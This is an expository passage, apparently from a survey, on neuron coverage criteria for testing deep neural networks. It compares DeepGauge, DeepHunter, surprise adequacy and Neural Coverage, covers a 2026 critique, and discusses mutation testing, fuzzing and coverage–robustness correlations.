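In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets and found that neuron coverage barely changed at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. They concluded that the metric could not distinguish tests that a network passes from tests it fails.

They blamed the single threshold, because one neuron's outputs may vary widely while another's stay close to their average. They also objected to rescaling the outputs separately for each input. In the example above, n₁ outputs 10 for picture A and 5 for picture B, but rescaling turns both into 1.

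For their replacement, they first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, lowₙ and highₙ. They call the range between them the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. The table defines their five criteria and applies them to pictures A and B, assuming every neuron's training range is 0 to 8.

| Criterion | Definition | Pictures A and B |
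|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Divide each neuron's range into k equal sections. Coverage is (sections reached) / (k × neurons). | With k = 2: 6/12 = 50% |
| Boundary coverage | (neurons pushed above highₙ + neurons pushed below lowₙ) / (2 × neurons) | 1/12 ≈ 8% |
| Strong activation coverage | (neurons pushed above highₙ) / (neurons) | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | (neurons among the k most active in their layer for at least one input) / (neurons) | With k = 2: 3/6 = 50% |
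| Top-k patterns | Number of different combinations of top-k neurons across the layers | With k = 2: 2 |

For k-multisection coverage, n₁'s output for picture B falls in its upper section, 4 to 8, and every other neuron's output falls in its lower section. For picture A, n₁'s output is 10, which is above its training range, so it counts towards the boundary criteria instead. The top two neurons are n₁ and n₃ for picture A, and n₁ and n₄ for picture B. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues used 1,000 or 10,000 sections, and k from 1 to 3 for the top-k criteria.

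Boundary and strong activation coverage match step 1 of the argument most closely, because they count only activity that never occurred on the training data. The top-k patterns capture combinations of neurons, and a clown could change these combinations even if each neuron had been active before.

### What happened when testers added adversarial examples

For each of four attacks, Ma and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial examples, added them to the 10,000 MNIST test digits, and measured the coverage of the combined set. The table shows the results of three of these attacks for LeNet-4, a network with 148 neurons. The JSMA attack tends to change few pixels.

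| Criterion | Test set | + fast gradient sign | + JSMA | + Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Boundary | 9.1% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong activation | 13.5% | 16.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 neurons | 62.2% | 63.5% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-3 patterns | 9,301 | 18,515 | 18,356 | 18,194 |

Most of the coverage values rose, and on ImageNet the values for the boundary criteria sometimes more than doubled. Ma and colleagues inferred that tests with higher coverage might have a better chance of finding defects. They cautioned that, as in ordinary software, higher coverage does not guarantee finding new defects.

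Coverage may have risen in the experiment simply because each combined set was twice as large as the original. Under all five criteria, adding tests can raise coverage but never lower it. On ResNet-50, the 5,000 original ImageNet pictures had 4,999 top-k patterns, and the combined set of 10,000, which included the fast gradient sign examples, had 9,998. Nearly every picture had its own pattern, so adding 5,000 ordinary photographs would probably have raised the count just as much.

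Test set size can't explain the differences between attacks, since every attack added the same number of pictures. On VGG-19, another ImageNet network, boundary coverage rose from 2.8% to 8.7% with fast gradient sign examples but only to 2.9% with Carlini and Wagner examples. Ma and colleagues call the Carlini and Wagner attack arguably the most effective at fooling networks with small changes, and suggest that its changes are harder to detect because they are smaller and disturb the network less. If so, boundary coverage depends more on how strongly an attack disturbs the neurons than on whether the network misclassifies the picture.

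A rise in coverage after adding adversarial examples therefore shows that they caused some internal activity that the original tests did not. To show that the activity is connected with failure, a tester would need at least two comparisons:

- the same number of new, unaltered pictures,
- the same number of pictures with similar alterations that the network still classifies correctly.

A network can fail without any new activity. When an attacker darkens a dog photograph, the brightness neuron in the cat and dog network has the same output as it does for many ordinary cat photographs, so coverage would not rise under any of the five criteria. Step 3 of the argument does not follow from step 2 here, because the test set missed the error even though it had already exercised the behaviour that caused it.

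### Coverage as a guide for fuzzing

Fuzzing is a long-established way of testing ordinary programs. A fuzzer makes random changes to an input, runs the program, and keeps any changed input that reaches new code, so that later changes can build on it. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, did the same for networks, with neuron coverage criteria in place of code coverage:

1. Pick a batch of pictures from a pool.
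2. Change each picture at random, for example its contrast, brightness, blur, position or angle.
3. Discard pictures that have changed too much.
4. Report the pictures that the network gets wrong.
5. Put the other changed pictures in the pool if together they raise coverage.

Xie and colleagues used two rules to keep the true label the same. The fuzzer may move, scale, shear or rotate a picture only once, because repeating such changes can make it meaningless. When the fuzzer changes pixel values, it must either change less than a fraction α of the pixels, by any amount, or change every pixel by less than β × 255.

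A later study that used this kind of limit set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4. With β = 0.4, every pixel can change by almost 102 on the 0–255 scale, compared with the budget of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. A fuzzer can therefore find failures well outside the usual budgets, but its oracle is less reliable. People had deliberately turned MNIST digits into other digits within 0.4 per pixel, although random changes in brightness or blur are much less likely to change the digit.

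Xie and colleagues tested seven networks with six criteria. They report that guidance significantly raised coverage and that the tests exposed errors, some of which appeared only after quantization. Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory. The rise in coverage only weakly supports step 4, because the fuzzer keeps any test that raises coverage. The errors are better evidence, provided the guided search finds more of them than an unguided one would.

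### Surprise adequacy

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) criticized evaluations of coverage criteria for mostly showing a correlation with adversarial examples and seldom using the criteria to guide testing. They also wanted a score for each input, so that a tester could choose between two images. Their score, surprise adequacy, measures how much the network's activity on an input differs from its activity on the training data.

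They record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list, the activation trace. There are two versions of the score:

- Likelihood-based surprise is −log f(x), where f estimates how common traces like that of x are in the training data. Rarer traces have higher scores.
- Distance-based surprise is a/b. Here a is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class.

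Suppose a network answers "dog" for a new picture. The picture's trace is 2 away from the nearest "dog" trace in the training data, and that "dog" trace is 4 away from the nearest trace of another class. The surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. If the new picture's trace were 6 away from the same "dog" trace, the surprise would be 6/4 = 1.5.

To turn these scores into coverage, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper limit U, divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and compute

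SC(T) = (number of buckets that contain the score of at least one input) / n.

With U = 2 and n = 4, the buckets end at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Pictures scoring 0.5 and 1.5 fill two buckets, so coverage is 50%. Another picture scoring 0.4 adds nothing, and neither does one scoring 2.7, which is above the limit. The limit reflects their view that a good test should be surprising but not too surprising, since a picture of a traffic sign is little use for testing an animal classifier.

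On ordinary test pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower on sets with more surprising pictures. This supports step 1 without relying on adversarial examples. Adversarial examples also tended to be more surprising. A simple detector using the distance-based score for all neurons ranked adversarial pictures above ordinary ones 97% to 99% of the time on MNIST and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

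The last hidden layer of the MNIST network was a clear exception. There, the likelihood-based score ranked Carlini and Wagner examples above ordinary digits only 38% of the time, so these misclassified digits were usually less surprising than the ordinary ones.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo then started with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and added 1,000 adversarial examples at a time. BIM-A and BIM-B are two versions of an attack that repeatedly takes small gradient sign steps.

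| Tests | Distance-based surprise coverage | Neuron coverage | Strong activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 66.2% | 26.2% | 12.6% |
| + fast gradient sign | 70.1% | 26.3% | 13.7% |
| + BIM-A | 70.6% | 26.3% | 13.8% |
| + BIM-B | 80.9% | 26.3% | 47.1% |
| + JSMA | 83.4% | 26.3% | 47.2% |
| + Carlini and Wagner | 84.1% | 27.0% | 47.7% |

Each step made the test set at most 10% larger, so size is less of a confound than when Ma and colleagues doubled it. Neuron coverage again barely changed. Strong activation coverage rose by 0.1 points with BIM-A and by 33.3 points with BIM-B, although each attack added 1,000 pictures. If the metric tracked errors, two equally large sets of adversarial examples should raise it by similar amounts.

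The retraining experiment came closer to testing step 4. Kim, Feldt and Yoo retrained networks on 100 adversarial or synthetic pictures, chosen either from the full range of surprise scores or from only the lowest quarter, half or three quarters. The full range gave the best results in 13 of 23 comparisons, whereas we would expect about six if the range made no difference. A spread of surprise scores therefore seems useful for choosing training pictures. But most of the experiments measured success on adversarial examples, and in their survey Zhang and colleagues called for more work on how surprise relates to natural errors.

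### Neural Coverage and a test with harmless changes

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that the earlier criteria failed because they treated neurons separately and sorted continuous outputs into a few states. The paper appeared at a leading software engineering conference in 2023. It sets out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Four concern what the criterion measures:

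- the continuous output of each neuron,
- the correlations between neurons,
- the way a layer's outputs are distributed,
- how densely the outputs cluster.

The other four requirements are practical. The criterion should be able to use the training data, run as fast matrix operations, update with little computation when new inputs arrive, and have no settings to tune. The researchers report that only their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), meets all eight requirements.

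NLC is based on covariance, which measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together. For neurons i and j with outputs oᵢ and oⱼ, it is

cᵢⱼ = average of (oᵢ − average of oᵢ) × (oⱼ − average of oⱼ).

When i and j are the same neuron, this is the variance, which measures how widely its outputs spread. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances and divides by m². It then adds the results for all layers:

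NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose outputs are (0, 0) on one test and (2, 2) on another. Each neuron's output has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two is 1. The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Adding two tests with outputs (0, 2) and (2, 0) leaves the variances at 1 but reduces the covariance to 0, so the score falls to (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, even though the tests now include more combinations of outputs.

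Yuan and colleagues deal with such falls by updating the value only when it rises. As Kim and colleagues objected in their 2026 critique, this makes the result depend on the order of the tests.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC by building sets of tests and deciding in advance how a good criterion should rank them. They expected adversarial examples to score higher than the ordinary test set. They also made altered pictures that the network still classified correctly, and expected these to score above zero but below the test set. This is one of the comparisons that Ma and colleagues lacked. In a separate test of diversity, Yuan and colleagues expected noisy copies of just 100 pictures to score below the full test set.

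The table has the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Each value is the increase over the coverage of the training data. Neuron and strong activation coverage are in percentage points, and surprise coverage is the number of new buckets.

| Tests | Number of pictures | Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | Strong activation | Distance-based surprise | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 10,000 | 2.15 | 0 | 146 | 1.03 |
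| Noisy copies of 100 pictures | 10,000 | 2.52 | 0.97 | 307 | 0.05 |
| Noisy copies of 100 pictures | 100,000 | 4.54 | 2.62 | 426 | 0.47 |
| PGD examples from training pictures | about 50,000 | 1.43 | 23.22 | 785 | 22.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner examples from training pictures | about 50,000 | 0.90 | 2.73 | 336 | 2.4 |
| PGD examples from test pictures | about 10,000 | 0.41 | 13.04 | 590 | 8.60 |
| Harmless PGD changes | 1,000 | not reported | 0 | 463 | 0.20 |
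| Harmless Carlini and Wagner changes | 1,000 | not reported | 2.30 | 0 | 0.13 |

NLC ranked every set as Yuan and colleagues expected, on this network and on the two others they tested with CIFAR-10. Neuron coverage was higher for the ordinary test set than for any adversarial set. Strong activation and surprise coverage rose with adversarial examples, but also with harmless changes. A thousand altered pictures that did not fool the network added 463 surprise buckets, three times as many as the 10,000 ordinary test pictures. Yuan and colleagues concluded that these criteria respond to the alteration rather than to the error, which fits the uneven effects of different attacks in the earlier experiments.

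The evidence that NLC itself responds to errors is weaker than it looks, because the harmless sets had only 1,000 pictures. NLC starts from the 50,000 training pictures, so 1,000 new ones make up 2% of the total and 10,000 make up 17%. Its value for the noisy copies rose from 0.05 to 0.47 when their number increased tenfold, although all of them came from the same 100 pictures. If the score for the harmless PGD changes rose in the same way, 10,000 of them would score about 2, above the ordinary test set and contrary to the expected ranking.

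Even then, they would be well below the 8.60 for a similar number of PGD examples. NLC may therefore distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones to some extent. But PGD fooled these networks on over 98% of pictures, so the changes that left the answer the same were probably weaker.

Yuan and colleagues call their expected rankings "ground truth", but their ranking for adversarial examples assumes step 3 of the argument. Scoring coverage criteria against that ranking can show which criteria behave as step 3 predicts, but not whether criteria should behave that way.

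Their fuzzing experiment tests step 4 by counting errors. Starting from 1,000 test pictures, they used each criterion to guide random changes for up to six hours or 10,000 rounds. On ResNet-50, NLC produced a higher error rate than the other criteria or unguided changes. Its advantage was especially large over k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. Top-k patterns and a criterion that counts clusters of similar activation traces did fairly well.

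These results do not match the adversarial comparison. Boundary and strong activation coverage guided the fuzzer poorly, although both had been higher for adversarial examples than for the test set on all three networks. Top-k patterns and the cluster criterion guided it fairly well, despite having been lower for adversarial examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the boundary criteria gave the fuzzer too little feedback, because modern networks normalise their activity and random changes seldom push a neuron outside its training range. An attack that follows the gradient can easily push a neuron outside that range, which would explain why a criterion can respond strongly to adversarial examples but help little in finding errors without them.

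## The view that a coverage metric need not track adversarial examples

In the museum's ticket program, a test with lower statement coverage exposed a fault that tests with full coverage missed. People don't consider this a flaw in statement coverage, because the metric measures only how much of the program the tests ran.

Kim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks in a critique published at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. They argue that coverage measures breadth, so a good metric need not score a set of adversarial examples above a set of ordinary pictures. They mainly criticize Neural Coverage (NLC), the metric based on covariance, and the rankings of test sets that its designers used to validate it. Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped design surprise adequacy, which competes with NLC.

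### Breadth and the ability to reveal faults

Yuan and colleagues expected adversarial examples to score higher on coverage than the ordinary test set because they reveal more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that a test set of edge cases can reveal many faults and still cover little.

Suppose one test set has 1,000 adversarial examples, all made from photographs of cats, and another has 1,000 ordinary photographs, 100 from each of ten classes. The network misclassifies every picture in the cat set and 50 in the mixed set. The cat set produces twenty times as many failures, but it doesn't test how the network handles ships or trucks, so a metric of breadth could reasonably score the mixed set higher.

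Kim and colleagues also separate security testing from functional testing. Security testing examines what an attacker can do, which adversarial examples help to show, while functional testing checks whether the network works on the inputs it will normally receive, including difficult ones near the boundary between two classes. They argue that no attack method can generate some of these difficult inputs, so a developer who tests only with adversarial examples may miss failures on those inputs. They want a test set to include ordinary, boundary, corner and adversarial cases.

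Others had made parts of this argument before. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) calls adversarial data "less meaningful" for judging surprise coverage because such inputs are rare in the real world. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* reports a 2019 argument by Zenan Li and three co-authors that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that a coverage criterion divides into regions, while naturally misclassified inputs are few and scattered. According to the summary in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), the regions may therefore be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. A region that an ordinary picture has already covered may still contain adversarial examples. Most regions probably contain no natural errors, so a tester could cover many new regions without finding any.

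Yuan and colleagues measured how much coverage each set added beyond that of the training data, so the comparison with a narrow test set does not quite fit. The training pictures had already covered most ordinary behaviour, and 10,000 more of the same kind might well add less coverage than a set of edge cases. A metric of breadth could then correctly rank the adversarial examples higher.

But it would not have to, because a network can also fail without any new activity, as the cat and dog network does when an attacker darkens a dog photograph.

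### Three properties of a coverage criterion

Kim and colleagues ask for three properties that statement coverage has and NLC lacks. The first is monotonicity, which means that adding tests never lowers coverage. For a coverage function f and any test sets X and Y,

if X ⊆ Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).

NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's outputs, which can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. Yet the larger set contains every test in the smaller one and may be better if the new inputs are interesting boundary cases.

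The second requirement is order independence. NLC fails it because Yuan and colleagues added a rule that discards any test that would lower the score. The table shows this rule applied to the same four tests in three orders.

| Order | Tests kept | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | +10, −10 | 100 |
| +10, +5, −10, −5 | +10, +5, −10 | 72.2 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | all four | 62.5 |

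The third requirement is an upper bound. Neuron coverage can't exceed 100%, so a developer can set a target and stop when they reach it. But NLC has no maximum. Activations of +20 and −20 would give a variance of 400, and the formula doesn't define how much is enough.

Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum for NLC and advise developers to push it as high as they can. They point out that the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring neuron coverage on ResNet-50 to 100% at a threshold of 0.2, after which the metric gives no further guidance. This is a fair criticism of neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues concede that full coverage is seldom practical even in ordinary software, but developers of such software can still aim for a reasonable percentage.

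Criteria that sort activity into regions are monotone and independent of order by design, because a region stays covered once a test has reached it. Kim and colleagues attribute NLC's problems to two requirements its designers set, that a criterion describe continuous outputs exactly and have no settings to tune. They think a continuous criterion could still be monotone if it measured something like volume. For a single neuron, that could be the distance between its lowest and highest outputs. Outputs of +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, and adding +5 and −5 leaves it at 20, whatever the order.

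Monotonicity also limits what adding or swapping tests can show. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* started with 1,000 MNIST digits and replaced a growing share of them with adversarial examples. A good metric was expected to rise. Keeping the set the same size is better than doubling it. But neither set contains the other, so a monotone metric could fall if the removed digits had covered something that the adversarial examples did not.

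### What one number leaves out

Kim and colleagues also object that NLC reduces a layer's covariances to a single score, so two layers can score the same even though their neurons are related in different ways. Suppose two layers each have three neurons, and each neuron has a variance of 4. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, and so do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. NLC adds the variances and counts each covariance twice, so the totals are 12 + 4 × 1 = 16 and 12 + 2 × 2 = 16. It then divides by the nine entries in the covariance matrix, which gives both layers a score of 16/9, or about 1.78.

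Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume the outputs spread over. It is 56 for the layer with two weaker links and 48 for the layer with one stronger link. The determinant takes longer to compute, and they acknowledge that it would not give NLC the three missing properties. A single neuron whose output never changes also makes the determinant zero, however much the other neurons vary.

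### Reordered tests and a dominant layer

To see how much the order matters in practice, Kim and colleagues computed NLC on the ordinary test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same three types of network as Yuan and colleagues. They shuffled each test set 20 times. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest scores, as a percentage of the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
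|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG-16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

Without shuffling, the score was the same every time. A developer who saw NLC fall by 10% after a change to the tests could not tell whether the tests had become worse or had run in a different order. But the effect of test order is too small to account for the larger differences that Yuan and colleagues reported. On ResNet-50, their PGD examples added about 22 times as much NLC as the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

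The way NLC combines layers could matter more for that comparison. NLC is supposed to describe every layer, but Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total score on every network and dataset they tested. Covariance grows with the square of the outputs, so a layer whose outputs are ten times larger contributes a hundred times as much, other things being equal.

One could defend this by saying that the deepest layers represent the most meaningful features, and that designers of earlier criteria often chose a deep layer on purpose. Kim and colleagues reply that Yuan and colleagues did not intend it. They recommend reporting coverage for each layer separately, much as programmers see coverage for each file. The drawback is that some test sets then cannot be clearly ranked, because one may cover an early layer better and another a late one.

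The dominance of the last layer also suggests a simpler explanation of why NLC responds so strongly to PGD. In these classifiers the last layer produces the score for each class, and PGD pushes those scores towards a wrong answer. NLC may therefore mainly measure how extreme the scores have become. Computing NLC without the last layer would test this explanation.

### Forty-four mutants against forty-six

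Yuan and colleagues had expected their 1,000 pictures with harmless adversarial changes to score lower on coverage than the 10,000 ordinary test pictures, since there were fewer of them and they caused no errors. Kim and colleagues object that such changes still push a picture towards the decision boundary. If a developer later retrains the network and the boundary moves slightly, these pictures may be the first it misclassifies.

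They tested this with mutants, which are copies of a network with a fault added on purpose. They made the mutants with DeepCrime, a tool that three of the five critics had created. It offers 24 kinds of change to the training data or code, based on real faults made by developers, according to *DeepMetis* (2021). Examples include wrong labels and a badly chosen learning rate.

A network's accuracy varies a little each time someone trains it, so a lower score alone does not reveal a fault. *MuFF* (2025) explains how DeepCrime handles this:

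1. Plant the fault, for example by changing how many times training passes through the data.
2. Train 20 copies with the fault and 20 without it.
3. Measure the accuracy of all 40 copies on the test set.
4. Count the mutant as killed if the two groups of accuracies differ by more than chance would explain.

Kim and colleagues generated 101 mutants for CIFAR-10. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them, and the set with harmless adversarial changes killed 46.

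A difference of two mutants is weak evidence that the altered pictures are better at finding faults. If they killed the same 44 mutants as the other set plus two more, the result could easily be chance. With two equally good sets, any two mutants killed by only one set would both be killed by the same set half the time. Kim and colleagues call their counterexamples preliminary.

The result makes it harder to assume that the altered pictures are much worse, as the expected ranking required. But Kim and colleagues do not state how many pictures their altered set contained. They say they made it by altering the original test set, and if they altered most of it, they removed the tenfold difference in size that was one of the two reasons to expect the ranking.

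The experiment also measured the ability to reveal faults, not coverage. It therefore bears on whether Yuan and colleagues ranked their test sets correctly, but it can't show that coverage and fault detection diverge in neural networks. Kim and colleagues support that claim mainly with the comparison to ordinary software.

### Noisy copies and diversity

Kim and colleagues also dispute the diversity ranking, in which Yuan and colleagues assumed that noisy copies of 100 pictures are less diverse than the full test set. Kim and colleagues compared histograms of neuron activations using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. They averaged over 20 retrained networks.

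Noisy copies of 100 well-spread CIFAR-10 pictures had a divergence of about 0.00008 from the full test set. When all 100 originals came from one cluster of similar activity, the divergence was 0.0114, more than 140 times as large. Noisy copies can therefore closely resemble the full set if the originals are varied. Another method sorts pictures into clusters and checks how many clusters a test set reaches. With this method, 40 pictures were enough to represent all 10,000.

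Kim and colleagues conclude that diversity depends on how one measures it. That seems right, but few testers would replace 10,000 pictures with 40. Two sets can also have histograms that look the same even though only one set contains a rare and troublesome input. The results therefore cast as much doubt on these measures of diversity as on the assumed ranking.

### What coverage is for

If a metric need not respond to any particular kind of failure, developers need some other reason to use it, and they have one in ordinary software. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by picking existing tests at random, with 1,000 suites of each size. They planted faults in the programs and counted how many each suite detected. Among suites of the same size, coverage had only a low to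 moderate correlation with the share of faults detected, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more strongly correlated.

Inozemtseva and Holmes advise against using coverage as a quality target but still recommend it for finding the parts of a program that need more tests.

An uncovered neuron is much less informative than uncovered code. Yuan and colleagues point out that a neuron counted as inactive can still affect the network's answer. At a threshold of 0.75, for instance, a neuron with an output of 0.6 counts as uncovered, yet it passes 0.6 to the next layer. Its calculation has run, and any harm it does may already have shown up in the result. Breadth alone is therefore a weaker reason for measuring coverage in a network than in a program.

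Kim and colleagues write that the primary goal of a coverage criterion is to make sure that tests can detect all or most of the faults that might otherwise appear in real use. They object to judging criteria only by adversarial examples. They propose to use varied faults and nested test sets as well, and to check how well the criteria guide the generation of new tests.

Kim and colleagues also considered a purely theoretical comparison. One criterion subsumes another if every test set that fully satisfies it also satisfies the other. For example, full boundary coverage requires tests that push every neuron both above and below its training range, so it subsumes strong activation coverage, which only requires tests that push every neuron above its range. But a ReLU neuron whose lowest training output is 0 can never go below 0, so full boundary coverage may be impossible. Kim and colleagues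 expect most criteria for networks to be incomparable, meaning that neither subsumes the other. Even when one criterion does subsume another, it isn't guaranteed to find more faults.

### Planted faults as a yardstick

The best benchmark would be a large collection of real faults, but Kim and colleagues say that no comprehensive one exists. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Morovati and others in which only 3.48% of the GitHub issues about deep learning faults were reproducible. Mutants are the practical substitute if they behave like real faults.

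Ahmed and colleagues checked this on 86 real bugs using two measures. Coupling strength is the probability that an input which detects a mutant also detects the real fault. Overlap is the number of inputs that detect both, divided by the number that detect at least one. If 10 inputs detect a mutant, 24 detect the real fault and 6 detect both, the coupling strength is 6/10 = 0.6, while the overlap is 6/28, or about 0.21.

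Those invented figures are close to the best that Ahmed and colleagues found. Most of the kinds of change that DeepCrime makes had a median coupling strength above 0.50, and the highest was about 0.60, but the median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Mutants made by altering an already trained network were generally less realistic. DeepCrime was therefore a sensible choice for Kim and colleagues, but a test set can kill many DeepCrime mutants and still miss most of the inputs that would reveal a real fault.

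### Nested test sets

Ranking two unrelated test sets requires an assumption about which is better. Kim and colleagues avoid this assumption by building a sequence of test sets in which each contains the one before it, so no set can be weaker than its predecessor. A tester then measures how much coverage rises at each step.

| Ages of the visitors tested | Statement coverage | Fault exposed |
|---|---|---|
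| 40 | 80% | No |
| 40, 70 | 100% | No |
| 40, 70, 65 | 100% | Yes |

Adding the 70-year-old visitor to the tests raises statement coverage, but adding the 65-year-old does not, so statement coverage fails to reflect the most important addition here. For networks, testers should also control for the number of added pictures by checking that the metric rises less when they add the same number of redundant pictures instead.

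### Coverage as a guide to new tests

Kim and colleagues accept one part of the original NLC evaluation, the fuzzing experiment, as properly designed. In that experiment, each metric guided random changes to pictures. These are the results for ResNet-50, given as wrong answers out of all the pictures the search produced.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
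| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

So NLC did best on a measure that Kim and colleagues endorse, even though it fails all three of their requirements for a coverage criterion. They accept that NLC is still useful for guiding automated test generation, apart from its problem with monotonicity. A search needs only a signal for choosing which images to keep, while a developer reading a coverage report needs a stable number with a known maximum.

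The comparison with unguided changes is slightly uneven. The guided searches tried up to 50 changes before moving on to another picture and kept a change only if it raised the score and stayed within set limits, whereas the unguided search kept every change and had no such limits.

Some researchers who judge a coverage metric by whether it helps to find failures still count adversarial examples. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 20.45% of the samples were adversarial when three coverage criteria together guided the changes, 4.56 percentage points more than with random changes. Neuron coverage alone reached 16.04%, only 0.15 points above random. This is a better use of adversarial examples than checking whether a metric rises when someone adds them, because it measures whether the metric helps to find failures.

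Failures other than adversarial examples can be just as useful. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) used seven criteria to guide searches on four image datasets, altering images with changes such as fog, rain and motion blur rather than limiting them to small perturbations. They then retrained the networks on the errors they found. Accuracy on altered images held out from retraining rose by an average of 77.53 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points.

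The choice of criterion had only a modest effect on these gains but a very large effect on how long the search took. A search guided by latent space class dispersion, which compares a picture's internal representation with the centre of each class, took about 128 minutes on average, while one guided by k-multisection coverage took more than two days. Every search in the comparison used some coverage criterion, so the results can help a developer choose between criteria but don't show how much any of them improved on random changes.

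## What experiments found on coverage, adversarial examples and robustness

Testers disagree about whether a coverage metric should respond to adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue in their 2026 critique of Neural Coverage that a metric need not. Experiments can test whether existing metrics do respond. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups looked for a correlation between coverage and robustness, and most found little or none. But they did not all measure the same thing. Some compared networks, some compared sets of tests for one network, and some looked at what happened after retraining.

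A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Spearman's coefficient compares each item's position in the two rankings.

### Coverage across networks and the CLEVER score

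Dong and colleagues tested whether high coverage is a sign of a robust network, using 100 networks. They trained 14 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, then attacked each with the fast gradient sign method, JSMA, and the Carlini and Wagner attack. For each attack, they retrained the network on its original data plus the successful adversarial examples, which produced 75 more networks. They then used eight criteria to measure how much of each network the ordinary test set covered.

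The main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far a picture can change before any adversarial example exists. Suppose a network gives the right label a score of 9 and the next best label a score of 6. If each unit of change to the picture can shrink this lead of 3 by at most 10, an attacker needs a change of at least 3/10 = 0.3. Nobody can compute this maximum rate exactly for a large network, so CLEVER measures the rate at random points near the picture and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows.

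A higher CLEVER score indicates a more robust network. An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, while CLEVER estimates a lower bound. The estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, because the random points it uses may miss the steepest one. CLEVER is also slow, taking 12 hours on a graphics card for one 22-layer network. Dong and colleagues used only 50 pictures for networks of that family.

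Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness scores (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29). If there were no ties, this means that the more robust of two networks had the lower coverage in roughly 58% to 65% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, three other criteria also correlated negatively with robustness, and only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation, which was weak. On MNIST, only neuron coverage correlated significantly with robustness.

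Dong and colleagues also computed a limit on how much each network could amplify a small change, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done for AlexNet. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with this limit on either dataset.

The negative correlations do not show that coverage makes a network fragile. The networks came from four families with different shapes, and a family might have low coverage and high robustness for unrelated reasons. Three quarters of the 100 networks were retrained copies of the rest, so the networks were not independent. They also may not have differed much in robustness, because Dong and colleagues retrained on a fixed collection of adversarial examples, which is a much weaker defence than making new ones with PGD throughout training. If all the networks were about equally fragile, small differences in their CLEVER scores would be partly noise.

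There is also little reason to expect a strong correlation between coverage and robustness. Testing a network does not change it, just as testing the museum's program does not repair it. The finding still matters to anyone who assesses networks, because it means they can't use coverage as a substitute for measuring robustness.

### Coverage across test suites and attack success

Coverage would be useful for testing a single network if test suites with higher coverage exposed more failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They built 2,095 test suites, each from 100 images spread evenly over the classes, and altered the images with PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack.

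Ordinary attacks change neuron coverage very little, so Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term that raises it. Their version of the Carlini and Wagner attack minimises

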